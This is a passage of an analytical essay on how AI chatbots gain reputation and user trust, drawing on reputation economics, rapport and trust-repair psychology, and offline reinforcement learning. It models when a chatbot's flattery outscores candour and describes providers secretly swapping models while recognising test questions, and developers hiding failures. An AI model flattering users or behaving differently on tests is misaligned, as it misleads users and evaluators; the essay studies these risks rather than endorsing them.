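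A longer record can even lead to worse conduct. Suppose users can see a chatbot's last hundred conversations, and one of them was careless. If they think the developer allows one lapse in every hundred, they put the chance of a lapse in their own conversation at about 1 per cent and continue to rely on the chatbot. The developer can then keep allowing lapses at that rate. If users could see only two or three conversations, the same lapse would look much more serious, and they might stop relying on the chatbot.

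All these models assume the record is genuine. Pei (2023), in *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, let some firms delete bad entries at a small cost, as a seller might by bribing or threatening a reviewer. A clean record then proves little unless it is long, so customers distrust firms with short records. If firms can expect to stay in business for a long time, building a reputation brings them almost no benefit, even when only a small share of firms might delete entries. Pei cites, as possible evidence of such deletion, Nosko and Tadelis's finding that 99.3 per cent of reviews on eBay were positive, although many customers were dissatisfied. An AI developer can similarly hide failures by choosing which test results to publish.

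### How reputations fail

**Nobody tries the product.** In the table above, even a user who checks an answer finds out whether the chatbot was careful. Users who stay away produce no such evidence. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which customers first decide whether to buy. In one equilibrium, nobody ever buys, because each customer expects bad service and never sees evidence to the contrary.

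**The product closes too early.** *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (Luo, 2025) showed that the risk of the whole business closing can make reputation useless even to a patient player whose every action is visible, because the game may end before partners stop doubting the player. One user leaving does no harm in the theory, which already assumes that each user comes once. Reputation regains its full value if the business is likely enough to survive to make good conduct worthwhile, and if partners with the same beliefs about the player always act the same way. A large company can probably survive its first 458 sceptical users, but a start-up with one product might not.

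**Users can't reliably tell a careful chatbot from a lucky one**, because a careful chatbot sometimes makes mistakes and a careless one is often right. In 2004, Martin Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that when partners have only this kind of imperfect evidence about conduct, a reputation can form but will not last. Once users are nearly certain that a chatbot is careful, they blame a bad answer on chance, so the developer can save money by allowing a little carelessness now and then. These lapses add up until users realise that the developer is not the kind that is always careful. Fudenberg and Levine's theorem still holds, because it is about the developer's average earnings as seen from the start. A developer may earn most of that money before its reputation wears out, but users who arrive later get worse service.

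**Wanting to look good can lead to bad conduct.** Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed this with the example of a car mechanic. Each car needs either a new engine or a cheap tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. He is honest and wants the right repair as much as his customers do. But they suspect he might be the sort who replaces every engine, and they can see which repairs he has made but not which ones the cars needed.

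Suppose a mechanic has, by bad luck, had several cars in a row that really needed new engines, and one more replacement would drive customers away for good. If the next car also needs an engine, he will do a tune-up instead to restore his reputation. The customer foresees this and stays away. He therefore loses his customers one engine replacement earlier than he feared, which gives him a reason to do a useless tune-up even earlier, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first engine. If he is patient enough, and a wrong repair hurts customers more than a right one helps them, nobody ever hires him.

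A chatbot could get into similar trouble if users suspected it of praising everything. After a run of good essays, honest praise would look like flattery, and the developer could protect the chatbot's reputation only by having it invent faults. In Sperisen's model, weak word of mouth removes this pressure, so the mechanic makes the right repair every time. Less information therefore helps when the long-run player already wants what its customers want, but it hurts when that player is tempted to cut corners.

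### When the model behind the name changes

Developers regularly replace their models, often under the same product name. In theory, the possibility of replacement can help keep a reputation valuable. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model in which an inept firm may replace a competent one at any time without customers noticing. If effort is not too burdensome, there is an equilibrium in which the competent firm always works hard. Customers never become quite certain about the firm, so each good result still improves their opinion. Without replacements, customers eventually become so sure the firm is competent that new results barely change their opinion, and the firm loses its reason to work hard.

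A developer may therefore have more reason to stay careful if its users still wonder whether each new version is as good as the last. The comparison is loose, because a developer usually announces a new model and decides how to train it. Its record with earlier models is evidence about its standards and methods, but weaker evidence about how the new model will behave. Evaluations of one model can also go out of date as soon as the next one replaces it.

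Sometimes users don't know which model they are getting. Businesses often use a model through an API, which lets their software send it requests, and they pay for the model by name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could secretly use a different model, and perhaps recognise test questions and use the real model only for those. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that if a provider replaces the model for only some requests, no single response will show it. Its statistical test, which compares many responses, detected when 10 per cent of them came from a replacement model at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarms in at most 6.9 per cent of tests on honest services. So outsiders can check whether a name still refers to the same model, but they need far more responses than most users would ever collect.

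Users may also blame one developer for another's product. In an experiment with 720 people, *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found that when one chatbot did something immoral, people thought worse of chatbots in general. Immoral acts by a human assistant also lowered opinions of human assistants, but the paper concludes that people are harsher towards AI systems as a group. If so, competitors share the reputational damage from a careless developer's failures, and careful developers have less to gain from a good record.

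### Reputation records for AI agents

Reviews, published evaluations and press reports give users some idea of how a chatbot has treated other people, but nobody can see the full record that the theory assumes. One recent project tried to create a shared public record for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as trading or buying services with little supervision. ERC-8004, a technical standard launched in January 2026 on the Ethereum blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together), lets anyone register an agent and post feedback on other people's agents. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined the records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. By then, the records included more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 pieces of feedback.

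| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers whose accounts looked coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of the registered agents offered any service, and most of the reviewers looked like *Sybils*, accounts that one person creates in bulk to pose as many people. *AgentValve* (2026) more cautiously calls these accounts candidates for coordinated campaigns, because the evidence is that their first money came from the same source. It reports that over 98 per cent of the feedback had no proof of payment or link to a task, so readers could not tell whether the reviewer had ever used the agent.

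The median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was about 5.5 US cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. The standard sets almost no limit on scores, so one extreme rating can outweigh all the others. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and Xiong and colleagues calculated that one more rating of about −155,000 would bring the average down to zero.

ERC-8004 was designed for users to choose which reviewers to count and for outside services to judge the reviewers, rather than for people to trust a plain average, but those services did not yet exist. The design also includes a separate register for independent checks of agents' work, which is closer to Pei's certificates, but nobody had put it into use on these blockchains by May. This market is also weak evidence about reviews of well-known chatbots, because it is open, only a few months old, and made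 up largely of placeholder agents. It does show that a public record is of little use if nobody checks that the reviewers were ever customers.

### Why a good reputation is not a relationship

An AI system's reputation comes from the experience of all its users, so a new user can rely on the same record as everyone else. A relationship depends on what two parties know about each other, and a shared record includes little of that. The more a chatbot adapts to each person, the less a user can learn from other people's experience about how it will treat her. Some of the users who objected when OpenAI retired GPT-4o felt close to that model, and the company's general reputation could not make up for losing it.

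The mathematics also changes when the same user keeps coming back. Mailath and Samuelson explain that a long-run player can convince a returning partner that it will keep behaving well under present conditions, but she may still not know what it would do if she changed her own behaviour. A programmer who checks every line may be sure that her coding assistant will be careful tomorrow, but not whether it would stay careful if she stopped checking. Someone who uses the assistant only once doesn't need to know this, but the programmer does. Other people's experience helps her only if they have stopped checking and reported what happened.

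Reputation also carries information in only one direction. A patient may agree to an operation because of a surgeon's record, but the surgeon can't learn from that record that this patient always says she is fine when she is in pain.

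## How trust and rapport change as people keep meeting

A surgeon who treats the same patient for years may learn to tell when she is in pain, whether or not she says so. The patient learns about the surgeon too, perhaps that he goes quiet when he is worried, and by the third appointment they can say less and still understand each other. Some such changes can happen within an hour of meeting, so an AI system could observe them in single conversations with many people. Others take months, or appear only after something has gone wrong.

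### What strangers and friends expect from a conversation

*The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990) divides rapport into three components. Mutual attention is each person's interest in what the other is saying or doing. Positivity is friendliness and warmth. Coordination is the sense of being in step, as when two people take turns speaking without awkward pauses. The components usually occur together, but one can be present without another. Old friends in a heated argument are well coordinated even though they aren't being warm. People competing to tell a newcomer a funny story are friendly but badly coordinated. Strangers at a busy crossing coordinate to avoid each other without taking any interest in each other.

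Attention, positivity and coordination all matter to rapport at every stage, but Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal argue that people weigh them differently as they get to know each other. At a first meeting, people want to know whether the other person likes them, so they judge rapport mainly by attention and positivity. They excuse some awkwardness because they don't expect strangers to know each other's habits. Later they feel freer to disagree and less obliged to be pleasant, but a badly timed interruption or a misread remark suggests that something is wrong. By then coordination matters more than positivity, while attention matters as much as it did at the start. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal based this on earlier theories of how relationships develop and did not measure the weights.

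If attention and warmth matter more than coordination in a first meeting, then first meetings mostly test the components of rapport that are easiest to fake. People can act interested and friendly without feeling either, and the other person may feel rapport anyway. Coordination is harder to fake because it is less under conscious control and depends on seeing things from the other person's point of view. An AI system trained on a million first meetings would get plenty of practice at attention and warmth but less at coordination. Text chat makes some coordination unnecessary, since the software determines whose turn it is, but the system would still have to learn what each user means, such as that one user's "hmm" is a request to rewrite the paragraph.

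Some evidence for the change comes from a study of teenagers who taught each other algebra, which Justine Cassell, who builds animated characters that talk with people, describes in *Artificial Intelligence for a Social World* (2019). Pupils who came with a friend worked with that friend, and the rest worked with a stranger. Teasing and insults were associated with larger gains in algebra among friends but smaller gains among strangers. Pairs of strangers also did better when the tutor softened criticism. The study did not measure which component of rapport the pupils valued, and the friends may have differed from the strangers in other ways. Still, the result is what one would expect if warmth matters less, and shared understanding more, once people know each other.

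An AI system that learned only from the strangers would learn never to tease anyone. If it learned from both groups without information about which pairs were friends, the two effects might cancel out, and teasing would seem to make no difference. To learn that teasing can help once a bond exists, the system needs data from people at different stages of acquaintance, including which stage each pair has reached.

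### Closeness in forty-five minutes

In 1973, the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed social penetration theory, which holds that relationships deepen through what people tell each other. Two people begin with safe topics and gradually move on to private ones, so what they know of each other grows in breadth and depth. One disclosure tends to prompt another of similar depth. Someone who mentions a money worry is likely to hear about one in return, and the response helps her decide whether to say more. Skipping the early steps seems intrusive. Bickmore and Cassell's *Relational Agents* gives the example of a stranger in the street who asks how much money you have in the bank.

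The steps need not take long, however. In *The Experimental Generation of Interpersonal Closeness*, Aron, Melinat and colleagues (1997) paired students who did not know each other and gave them 45 minutes together. In some pairs, the students took turns reading out 36 questions that both then answered. The questions became more personal. The first was whom they would most like as a dinner guest, and a later one was when they had last cried in front of someone. Other pairs made small talk about topics such as their last trip to the zoo.

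Afterwards, each student rated how close she felt to her partner on two scales. One showed seven pairs of circles, labelled for self and partner, that overlapped to different degrees. On a combined 7-point score, closeness averaged 4.06 after the personal questions and 3.25 after small talk, a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. About fifty pairs took part. Two further experiments found no overall difference in closeness when Aron and colleagues matched partners on important attitudes, told them to expect to like each other, or told them that the aim was to get close, though these experiments could have missed small effects.

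Students reported feeling surprisingly close. Across the three experiments, the pairs who did more than make small talk averaged 3.82 on the circles scale. When 296 other students rated the closest relationship in their lives on the same scale, about 30 per cent gave it a lower score. Aron and colleagues caution that people may use the scale differently for a stranger than for a friend. They also distinguish feeling close from behaving close, which means spending time together, sharing activities and influencing each other. They designed their procedure to produce only the feeling, and thought it unlikely to produce loyalty, dependence or commitment.

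About seven weeks after the third experiment, Aron and colleagues had answers covering 58 pairs. Of these, 57 per cent had talked again and 35 per cent had done something together. There was no comparison group, and the pairs might have talked anyway because they were taking the same course. They could also expect to see each other in class the next week, which gave them a reason to be considerate and perhaps to take an interest. Someone who confides in a chatbot and then closes the window cannot expect a later meeting of this kind. *Closeness and other affiliative outcomes generated from the Fast Friends procedure* also reports that few studies since 1997 have tested the procedure, which psychologists now call *Fast Friends*, against other activities.

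People will go through similar steps with a computer. Bickmore and Cassell cite an experiment by Youngme Moon in which a program made gradually more intimate disclosures about itself in text and invited users to do the same. Users found the program more attractive, told it more intimate things and became more likely to buy a product from it. The sequence Altman and Taylor described can therefore work even when one side has no private life to reveal. Between people, a disclosure is partly evidence of trust, because the listener could misuse it. Users may respond to a program's disclosures as if they were also evidence of trust, even though the program has nothing to lose by making them.

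### Friendship in two hundred hours

Jeffrey Hall, a communication researcher, found that becoming friends took much longer. He surveyed 355 adults who had moved in the previous six months, according to the University of Kansas' *How to make friends?* (2018). Each estimated how many hours they had spent with one person they had met since moving, and classed that person as an acquaintance, casual friend, friend or close friend. Hall also surveyed 112 first-year students three times during their first term about two people they had just met. Simply Psychology's *How many hours does it take to make a friend?* gives his estimates of how long it took to reach each stage.

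| Stage | Adults who had moved | First-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Casual friend | 94 hours | 43 hours |
| Friend | 164 hours | 57 hours |
| Good or best friend | 219 hours | 119 hours |

Hall's combined estimates were 40 to 60 hours together to become casual friends, 80 to 100 to become friends and more than 200 to become good friends. If the students' lowest figure, about 43 hours, applied to chatbots, someone who talked with one for ten minutes a day would need about eight and a half months to reach it.

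Some of these hours are a result of friendship, though, because people spend more time with someone they like. The figures are therefore not simply the time it takes to make a friend. Hall found that pairs who moved from one stage to the next doubled or tripled their time together within three weeks. The adults' figures are also inflated because they include hours spent together after the pairs became friends. Hall followed only relationships that lasted, so he could not say how long people try before they give up. Wellman's *331 Time & Close Friendship* reports that students who remained acquaintances rarely spent more than 30 hours together in nine weeks, but they may have spent little time together because they did not much like each other.

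How people spent the time also mattered. Hours together at work or in class were associated with less closeness, and leisure time with more. Among the students, catching up, joking and serious conversation predicted growing closeness, while small talk about sport or television predicted a decline. This fits the earlier experiment, in which personal questions produced more closeness than small talk over the same 45 minutes. So the hours a person spends using a chatbot to fix spreadsheets may be a poor guide to how close she feels to it.

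The two sets of results don't conflict, because Aron and colleagues measured a feeling at the end of a conversation and Hall measured what people called each other after weeks or months. A single evening can make two people feel close. Over forty hours, they also have many chances to let each other down, by arriving late, forgetting a promise or passing on a secret, and whether they do affects how much they trust each other.

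### A simple model of trust

One way to model trust is to count. Suppose a person's trust in a chatbot is the share of past dealings that went well, and that she begins as if she had already had two good dealings and two bad ones. With *g* good and *b* bad outcomes, including the imaginary four, her trust is

*t* = *g*/(*g* + *b*).

She therefore starts at 2/4, or 0.50. The imaginary dealings represent her initial opinion and keep her from concluding after one good answer that the chatbot is always right. The next table shows how one more dealing would change her trust.

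| Dealings so far | Trust now | After another success | After another failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| One good | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Eight good, two bad | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The same failure lowers trust by 0.10 after one good interaction but by only about 0.05 after ten mixed ones. An AI system that saw only first meetings would therefore overestimate how much one mistake damages an established relationship.

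People often say that trust is slow to build and quick to lose. The model has this property even though it counts every outcome equally. After a failure, trust falls to *g*/(*g* + *b* + 1). If *k* good outcomes follow, it becomes (*g* + *k*)/(*g* + *b* + 1 + *k*), which is back at its old level once

*k* ≥ *g*/*b*.

At a trust of 0.60, with three good outcomes and two bad, *g*/*b* is 1.5, so it takes two successes to make up for a failure. At 0.71 it takes three, and at 0.90 it takes nine. The more someone trusts a partner, the more successes it takes to make up for one failure, because she learns little from a success she already expected.

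This gives a stricter test of whether people overreact to failure. If each failure counts as much as *w* successes, recovery takes *w* times as long, or *wg*/*b* successes. Recovery can be slow even if failures and successes count equally, so to show that failures carry extra weight, a researcher would have to know how much people trusted their partner beforehand and find that recovery took longer than equal weighting implies.

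### Lies, promises and apologies

The psychologist Paul Slovic suggested in 1993 that lost trust can take a long time to rebuild and sometimes never returns. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested this idea with a game in which players had several rounds with the same partner. In each round, a player received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers measured trust by whether the player passed the money.

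Every partner followed the same preset pattern, returning nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Only the messages to players differed. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the players received a message saying that the partner would return a substantial amount. After the second round, some players received a promise of better conduct, an apology, or both, while others received neither.

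Players whose partner had behaved badly without lying came to trust that partner again after a run of good returns. If the partner had also lied to them, their trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of good returns. A promise made recovery significantly faster, but it worked less well when the partner had lied before.

The counting model can explain the recovery but not the effect of the messages, which cost nothing to send and did not change the payments. People seem to use each outcome to judge what kind of partner they have. A partner who returns nothing might be careless or confused about the game, but one who first promises money and then returns nothing has acted deliberately, so the broken promise is stronger evidence about the partner.

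"Never" may be too strong for a laboratory game, though. In the model, a player who cares only about money should pass her $6 if she thinks her partner is at least 2/3 likely to return $9. Suppose her trust starts at 0.75, as if she had seen three good outcomes and one bad. Two failures lower it to 0.50, and she then needs three good rounds to get back to 2/3. If she counts each lie as one further failure, her trust falls to 0.38 instead, and she needs seven good rounds. Her trust would eventually recover, but a short experiment could end before it did. Slow recovery and no recovery can look alike over a few rounds, and they would be even harder to tell apart in records of separate conversations.

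Trust also depends on why people think a partner behaved well. Schweitzer and colleagues cite an experiment by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan in which binding contracts hindered the growth of trust. People whose partners were bound by a contract attributed good behaviour to the contract rather than to the partners' character. A user might similarly give a chatbot little credit for keeping a secret if she thought it had no way to reveal it.

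The best response to a failure also depends on the kind of failure. In a study by Peter Kim and colleagues that Schweitzer and colleagues describe, people watched a video of a job applicant accused of filing an incorrect tax return. An apology led to more trust than a denial when the accusation was incompetence, but to less trust when it was dishonesty. The viewers judged the applicant after one interview, so the study could not show what happens if a denial later turns out to be false. An AI system that learned only from such moments might learn to deny serious accusations. A longer record, in which some users discovered the truth, would also include the trust lost when lies are discovered.

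### When the failures come early

In the counting model, a user's trust in a chatbot that gives eight good answers and two bad ones ends at 0.71, whatever their order. But trust falls to 0.33 before it rises if the bad answers come first, and climbs to 0.83 before it drops if they come last. A user who gives up whenever her trust falls below 0.40 would leave before seeing any good answers if the bad ones came first. The order of errors can therefore decide whether a relationship forms at all, even for someone who would weigh all ten answers equally.

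Schweitzer and colleagues showed players what their partner did in each round, even when the player had not passed the money, so a player who had stopped trusting still saw the partner improve. Someone who stops using a chatbot rarely gets such evidence, so trust is probably harder to recover in ordinary use than in the experiment, unless the user needs the system badly enough to keep trying it.

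Users who leave after early failures drop out of the developer's records, so the people with long histories are disproportionately those who had a good start or were willing to forgive a bad one. A system that learned to repair trust only from them would overestimate how patient new users are.

### More accurate trust, or just more of it

In their 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See urged designers to aim for calibrated trust rather than more trust. They also noted that people learn what a machine can do largely by relying on it. In the counting model, relying on the machine is enough to make trust accurate in the long run if the machine stays equally reliable and the user notices every mistake.

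Suppose a chatbot is right 80 per cent of the time. If a user checks every answer, her trust averages 0.71 after ten answers and 0.79 after a hundred, becoming both higher and better calibrated. Another user notices only half of the mistakes, so 90 per cent of the answers seem good to her. Her trust averages 0.79 after ten answers, which is almost exactly right, but only because her initial caution happens to offset the mistakes she misses. After a hundred answers it averages 0.88. Further use has made her trust less accurate. It is also harder to correct, because she has seen more apparent successes.

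People who ask a chatbot about subjects they don't know are more often in the second user's position. If they also check its answers less as their trust grows, they will miss a growing share of its mistakes. So rising trust over many sessions isn't enough to show that people are learning how reliable a system is. A study would have to compare their trust with the system's actual performance, preferably on both tasks it does well and tasks it does badly.

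The experiment on lies shows that people can correct their trust both downward and upward when the feedback is clear. Players lost trust when their partner kept the money and regained it when he began to share, unless he had lied. However, they believed they were dealing with a person, and they saw the result of every round.

Trust can also rise without any change in a system's reliability. In 2001, Bickmore and Cassell tested Rea, an animated estate agent shown life-sized on a screen, which interviewed people about the flat they wanted. Rea applied the theory of gradual disclosure by keeping a running score of its closeness to the user and raising each topic only once the score had reached that topic's minimum. Before it asked what someone could afford, it might remark that Boston had become expensive. Small talk raised the score, often regardless of the user's reply.

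In the experiment, a hidden person operated Rea from scripts with or without the small talk. The eighteen participants were mostly students. Small talk made no difference to how much introverts trusted Rea. Without it, extroverts trusted Rea less than introverts did, but with it they trusted Rea about as much. The extra trust was not a response to better service, because small talk did not make Rea any better at finding flats. Small talk also had no significant effect on how much people said they would pay for a flat, which suggests that people who report more trust on a questionnaire are not necessarily more willing to rely on the system with money. With so few people and only one session each, the experiment could not show whether the effect would last once users had seen how useful Rea's recommendations were.

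### What carries over from person to person

Several of these patterns are general enough for an AI system to learn from many people. People tend to disclose more about themselves to someone who has done the same, and questions that gradually become more personal produce more closeness than small talk. Bad conduct does more lasting damage when the person had falsely assured others that they would behave well, and a promise to do better speeds recovery if good conduct follows. The evidence comes mostly from students, and some of it from single experiments, so a developer would need to check these patterns on a wider range of people. A system could learn the disclosure patterns largely from single conversations, but it would have to follow the same people after they discovered a false assurance to learn how long the damage lasts.

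Other patterns depend on the kind of person. In the experiments on personal questions, pairs of students who preferred to keep their distance in relationships rated their closeness at 3.59 on the 7-point scale, compared with 4.10 for pairs of secure students. Pairs in which one partner was anxious about relationships felt about as close as the secure pairs but wished they had become closer. Pairs of introverts became less close than pairs of extroverts when nobody mentioned closeness, but the difference largely disappeared when getting close was the stated task. Aron and colleagues regard these findings as preliminary.

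How a system talks can also matter more to some people than to others. Cassell describes a five-week experiment in which children in Pittsburgh worked on science tasks with an animated child. With some children, the character discussed the task in African American vernacular English and switched to school English to practise a presentation. With the rest, it used only school English. Children who worked with the first version used more hypotheses, evidence and conclusions in their own talk, which Cassell attributes to the greater rapport they felt. The gain was larger among children with lower reading scores.

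Knowledge about differences of this sort is still partly general. A system with enough introverted users could learn how introverts tend to respond and apply that to a new user once it identified her as an introvert. It might misclassify her, and many introverts don't fit the pattern, but the information it needs about her is of a kind it has already seen in other people.

If trust is measured as the share of good outcomes, a user with three good outcomes out of five and a user with sixty out of a hundred both have a trust of 0.60. They might give the same answer if asked how far they trusted the chatbot. After one more failure, the first user's trust drops to 0.50 and the second's to 0.59. The system could have learned from other people how trust responds to failure, but it would need each user's history to predict which of them is about to leave.

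## What short records can reveal about long relationships

Few developers have complete histories of long relationships. Most of their records cover a single conversation, or a few sessions with someone who then stopped coming. How much these records reveal about a long relationship depends more on which changes they include than on how many records there are.

### Flattery or candour

Suppose a new user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. The chatbot can praise the plan or point out the flaw. Using invented numbers, suppose she would give a flattering session a score of 0.8 and a candid one 0.6, because praise is pleasant. Flattery never makes her trust the chatbot, but each candid session has a 0.1 chance of doing so. Once she trusts it, every later session scores 2, because she brings more important problems and acts on the answers. After any session, she comes back with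 probability δ.

If the chatbot always flatters her, the expected total is 0.8/(1 − δ).

For candour, let *T* be the expected total from a user who already trusts the chatbot, and *N* the total from one who doesn't yet. Then *T* = 2/(1 − δ), and

*N* = 0.6 + δ(0.1*T* + 0.9*N*).

A candid session scores 0.6. If the user returns, she has a 0.1 chance of being worth *T* from then on and a 0.9 chance of still being worth *N*. Solving for *N* gives

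*N* = (0.6 − 0.4δ) / ((1 − δ)(1 − 0.9δ)).

The two totals are equal when 0.8(1 − 0.9δ) = 0.6 − 0.4δ, at δ = 0.625. Flattery has the higher total below that value, where users average fewer than about 2.7 sessions, and candour has the higher total above it. The next table shows how the totals build up when δ is 0.9, which gives an average of ten sessions per user.

| Sessions counted | Flattery | Candour |
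|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 2.68 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 3.39 |
| 10 | 5.21 | 6.55 |
| All | 8.00 | 12.63 |

A developer who compared the totals after four sessions would still choose flattery.

### What two sessions in a row show

Single sessions with new users show only 0.8 for flattery against 0.6 for the alternative, so flattery looks better whatever δ is, and a million more such sessions would not change that.

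Pairs of consecutive sessions with the same user show much more. Of the users who return after a candid first session, 10 per cent have a second session that scores 2, compared with none of those who return after a flattering one. Pairs that begin with a trusting user show that her trust lasts, and the share of sessions with no successor gives 1 − δ. The equation for *N* requires no other data, so the developer can calculate the value of a relationship of any length from records that are two sessions long, as long as those records include every step by which the relationship changes.

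A hundred pairs would usually be enough to choose correctly. If the chance of winning a user's trust is *q* instead of 0.1, candour is better when δ(0.2 + 1.2*q*) is more than 0.2. At δ = 0.9, that means any *q* above 1.9 per cent. If the true chance is 0.1, about ten users in a hundred pairs would become trusting, and rarely fewer than four, which is still above that threshold.

The return rate needs more care because flattery might also affect it. If 94 per cent of flattered users returned after each session, compared with 90 per cent of the others, flattery would be worth 13.3 and would be the better option after all.

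### Joining short records together

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this kind of inference "stitching". *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it as combining parts of different recorded runs into runs that nobody recorded. Older methods do this implicitly, through a calculation called a Bellman backup. In the table above, for example, the total for five sessions is the score of the present session plus δ times the total for four. Each row therefore follows from the one before it, and no step uses more than two consecutive sessions.

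Stitching works well in mazes. In *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024), a model trained on short runs, very few of which reached the goal, still reached the goal from random starting points. Newer methods such as *ASTRO* (2025) construct the joined runs explicitly, which helps information about late rewards reach the earlier steps.

However, the bias in standard estimates of long-run value accumulates with the number of steps, according to *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (Zheng, Zhan and Yan, 2026). If a developer overestimates the value of every session by 0.05, the total is too high by 0.05/(1 − δ), which is 0.5 when δ is 0.9 and 5 when it is 0.99. Zheng and colleagues reduce the problem by using steps of different lengths, and report better results than fixed-step methods across 50 simulated tasks.

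Records of maze runs are also easier to join than records of relationships. A maze record shows exactly where each run was, and what can happen next depends only on that position, so two runs that pass through the same square are interchangeable from there on. To join one user's first month to another user's second, a developer has to assume that the two people were interchangeable where the records meet.

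### What the transcript leaves out

Trust often leaves no trace in a conversation. One user pastes a chatbot's answer straight into a contract and another has a lawyer check it first, but both may just type "thanks". A developer who sees only the transcripts would assign them the same level of trust.

Users also differ in ways that no one recorded. In the example so far, every user has a 0.1 chance of coming to trust the chatbot after each candid session. Imagine a second population in which 10 per cent of users trust it after their first candid session and the other 90 per cent never will. Pairs of first and second sessions look identical in the two populations. But in the second one, at δ = 0.9, candour is worth 18.6 with each of the few and 6 with everyone else. The average is about 7.3, so flattery, at 8, is now better. (Better still, at about 8.9, is to be candid once and then flatter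 anyone who didn't respond, though a chatbot could do this only if it remembered each user.)

Later pairs would reveal the difference, because nobody in the second population starts to trust the chatbot after the second session. The developer therefore needs pairs from every stage of relationships, however many it has from the beginning.

The 10 per cent figure describes everyone in the first population but no one in the second. Psychologists have long worried about such averages. Peter Molenaar used a mathematical theory of ergodic processes to work out when results about groups also hold for the individuals in them. They do only if the process is the same for everyone and its average and variability stay constant over time. A growing relationship changes over time by definition, so it doesn't meet the second condition.

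Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, use typing to illustrate the danger of applying group patterns to individuals. Across a group of typists, the faster ones make fewer mistakes because they have more practice. But any one typist makes more mistakes when she speeds up. Similarly, a snapshot of chatbot users might show that those who receive the bluntest criticism trust the chatbot most, perhaps because people ask for bluntness once they trust it. That wouldn't mean a blunter answer today would make a particular user more trusting.

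To see how often groups and individuals differ, Fisher and colleagues reanalysed six datasets, mostly about mood, in which the same people had answered the same questions dozens of times. They arranged each dataset as a grid in which each row served as a one-time survey of many people and each column as one person's history.

Averages carried over well, with rows and columns giving about the same mean for 14 of the 15 variables. Relationships between variables often did not. In one dataset of 78 people, depressed mood and worry had an average correlation of 0.71 across people (on a scale where 1 is a perfect match), but only 0.40 within one person over time. Individuals varied around that 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.22, whereas chance alone would produce roughly 0.07 with about 130 answers per person. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes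 a more striking case from the same study. Fear and avoidance rose together in every survey-style comparison, but in a few individuals avoidance went down as fear went up.

Fisher and colleagues emphasise that correlations varied two to four times as much between individuals as between surveys. That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because every survey in a dataset included largely the same people, so the results were bound to be similar. The differences between individuals are still much too large to ignore. An AI system with a snapshot of a million users could estimate their average trust quite well and still be wrong about what would raise or lower any one user's trust.

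### Trust that takes many sessions

Suppose instead that everyone comes to trust the chatbot, but only after ten candid sessions in a row. At δ = 0.9, about 35 per cent of users stay that long. Candour is then worth 10.9 on average, still more than flattery.

A developer could easily miss this if she tests the two approaches by tossing a coin before each session to choose between candour and flattery. Only one in 1,024 runs of ten sessions will be candid throughout, so almost nobody will come to trust the chatbot. From pairs of sessions, she would then estimate that candour is worth about 6 and that flattery is better.

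The developer could assign each user permanently to one treatment and wait. She could also record how many candid sessions in a row each user has had. Pairs would then be enough again, because they would show that trust appears after the tenth candid session in a row. A huge number of users helps here, because about 340 of every million new users would happen to get ten candid sessions at the start and come back for an eleventh. But the developer has to know that the count matters before she can record it.

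### The users who stayed

When sceptical users leave, a chatbot can appear to build trust even if it doesn't. Suppose 100 users rate their trust in a chatbot out of 10. Forty sceptics rate it 2 and the other 60 rate it 6, so the average is 4.4. Over the next year, 30 of the sceptics leave, along with 6 of the others. The average among the remaining 64 is about 5.4, so trust seems to have risen by about a point, though nobody's opinion has changed. Even if every remaining user's rating had fallen by half a point, the average would still have risen to about 4.9.

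This happens with *repeated cross-sections*, which are surveys of whoever is there at the time. A *panel* follows the same people. In this example, a panel would show that those who stayed also averaged 5.4 at the start. A panel loses people too, but the researcher knows who left and what they had said before, and can sometimes ask them why they left.

Frequent users distort short records in a similar way. If a thousand people use a chatbot every day and another thousand use it once a month, a one-day sample will include all of the first group and about 33 of the second. Online companies call this activity bias. A system trained on such a sample would learn mainly how to treat people who already rely on it.

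### Early signs of late outcomes

Online companies have years of experience with these problems. They want to know how a change will affect people's behaviour over months or years, but most of their experiments last between a few days and three months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities have learned about estimating long-term effects from short experiments.

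One approach is to find early signals that predict the long-term outcome. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a method for combining many such signals into a *surrogate index*. In the chatbot example, a developer would run a short experiment comparing flattery with candour and record each user's early signals. She would then use older records, which include long-term outcomes, to work out how well each signal predicted them, and apply those predictions to estimate the experiment's long-term results.

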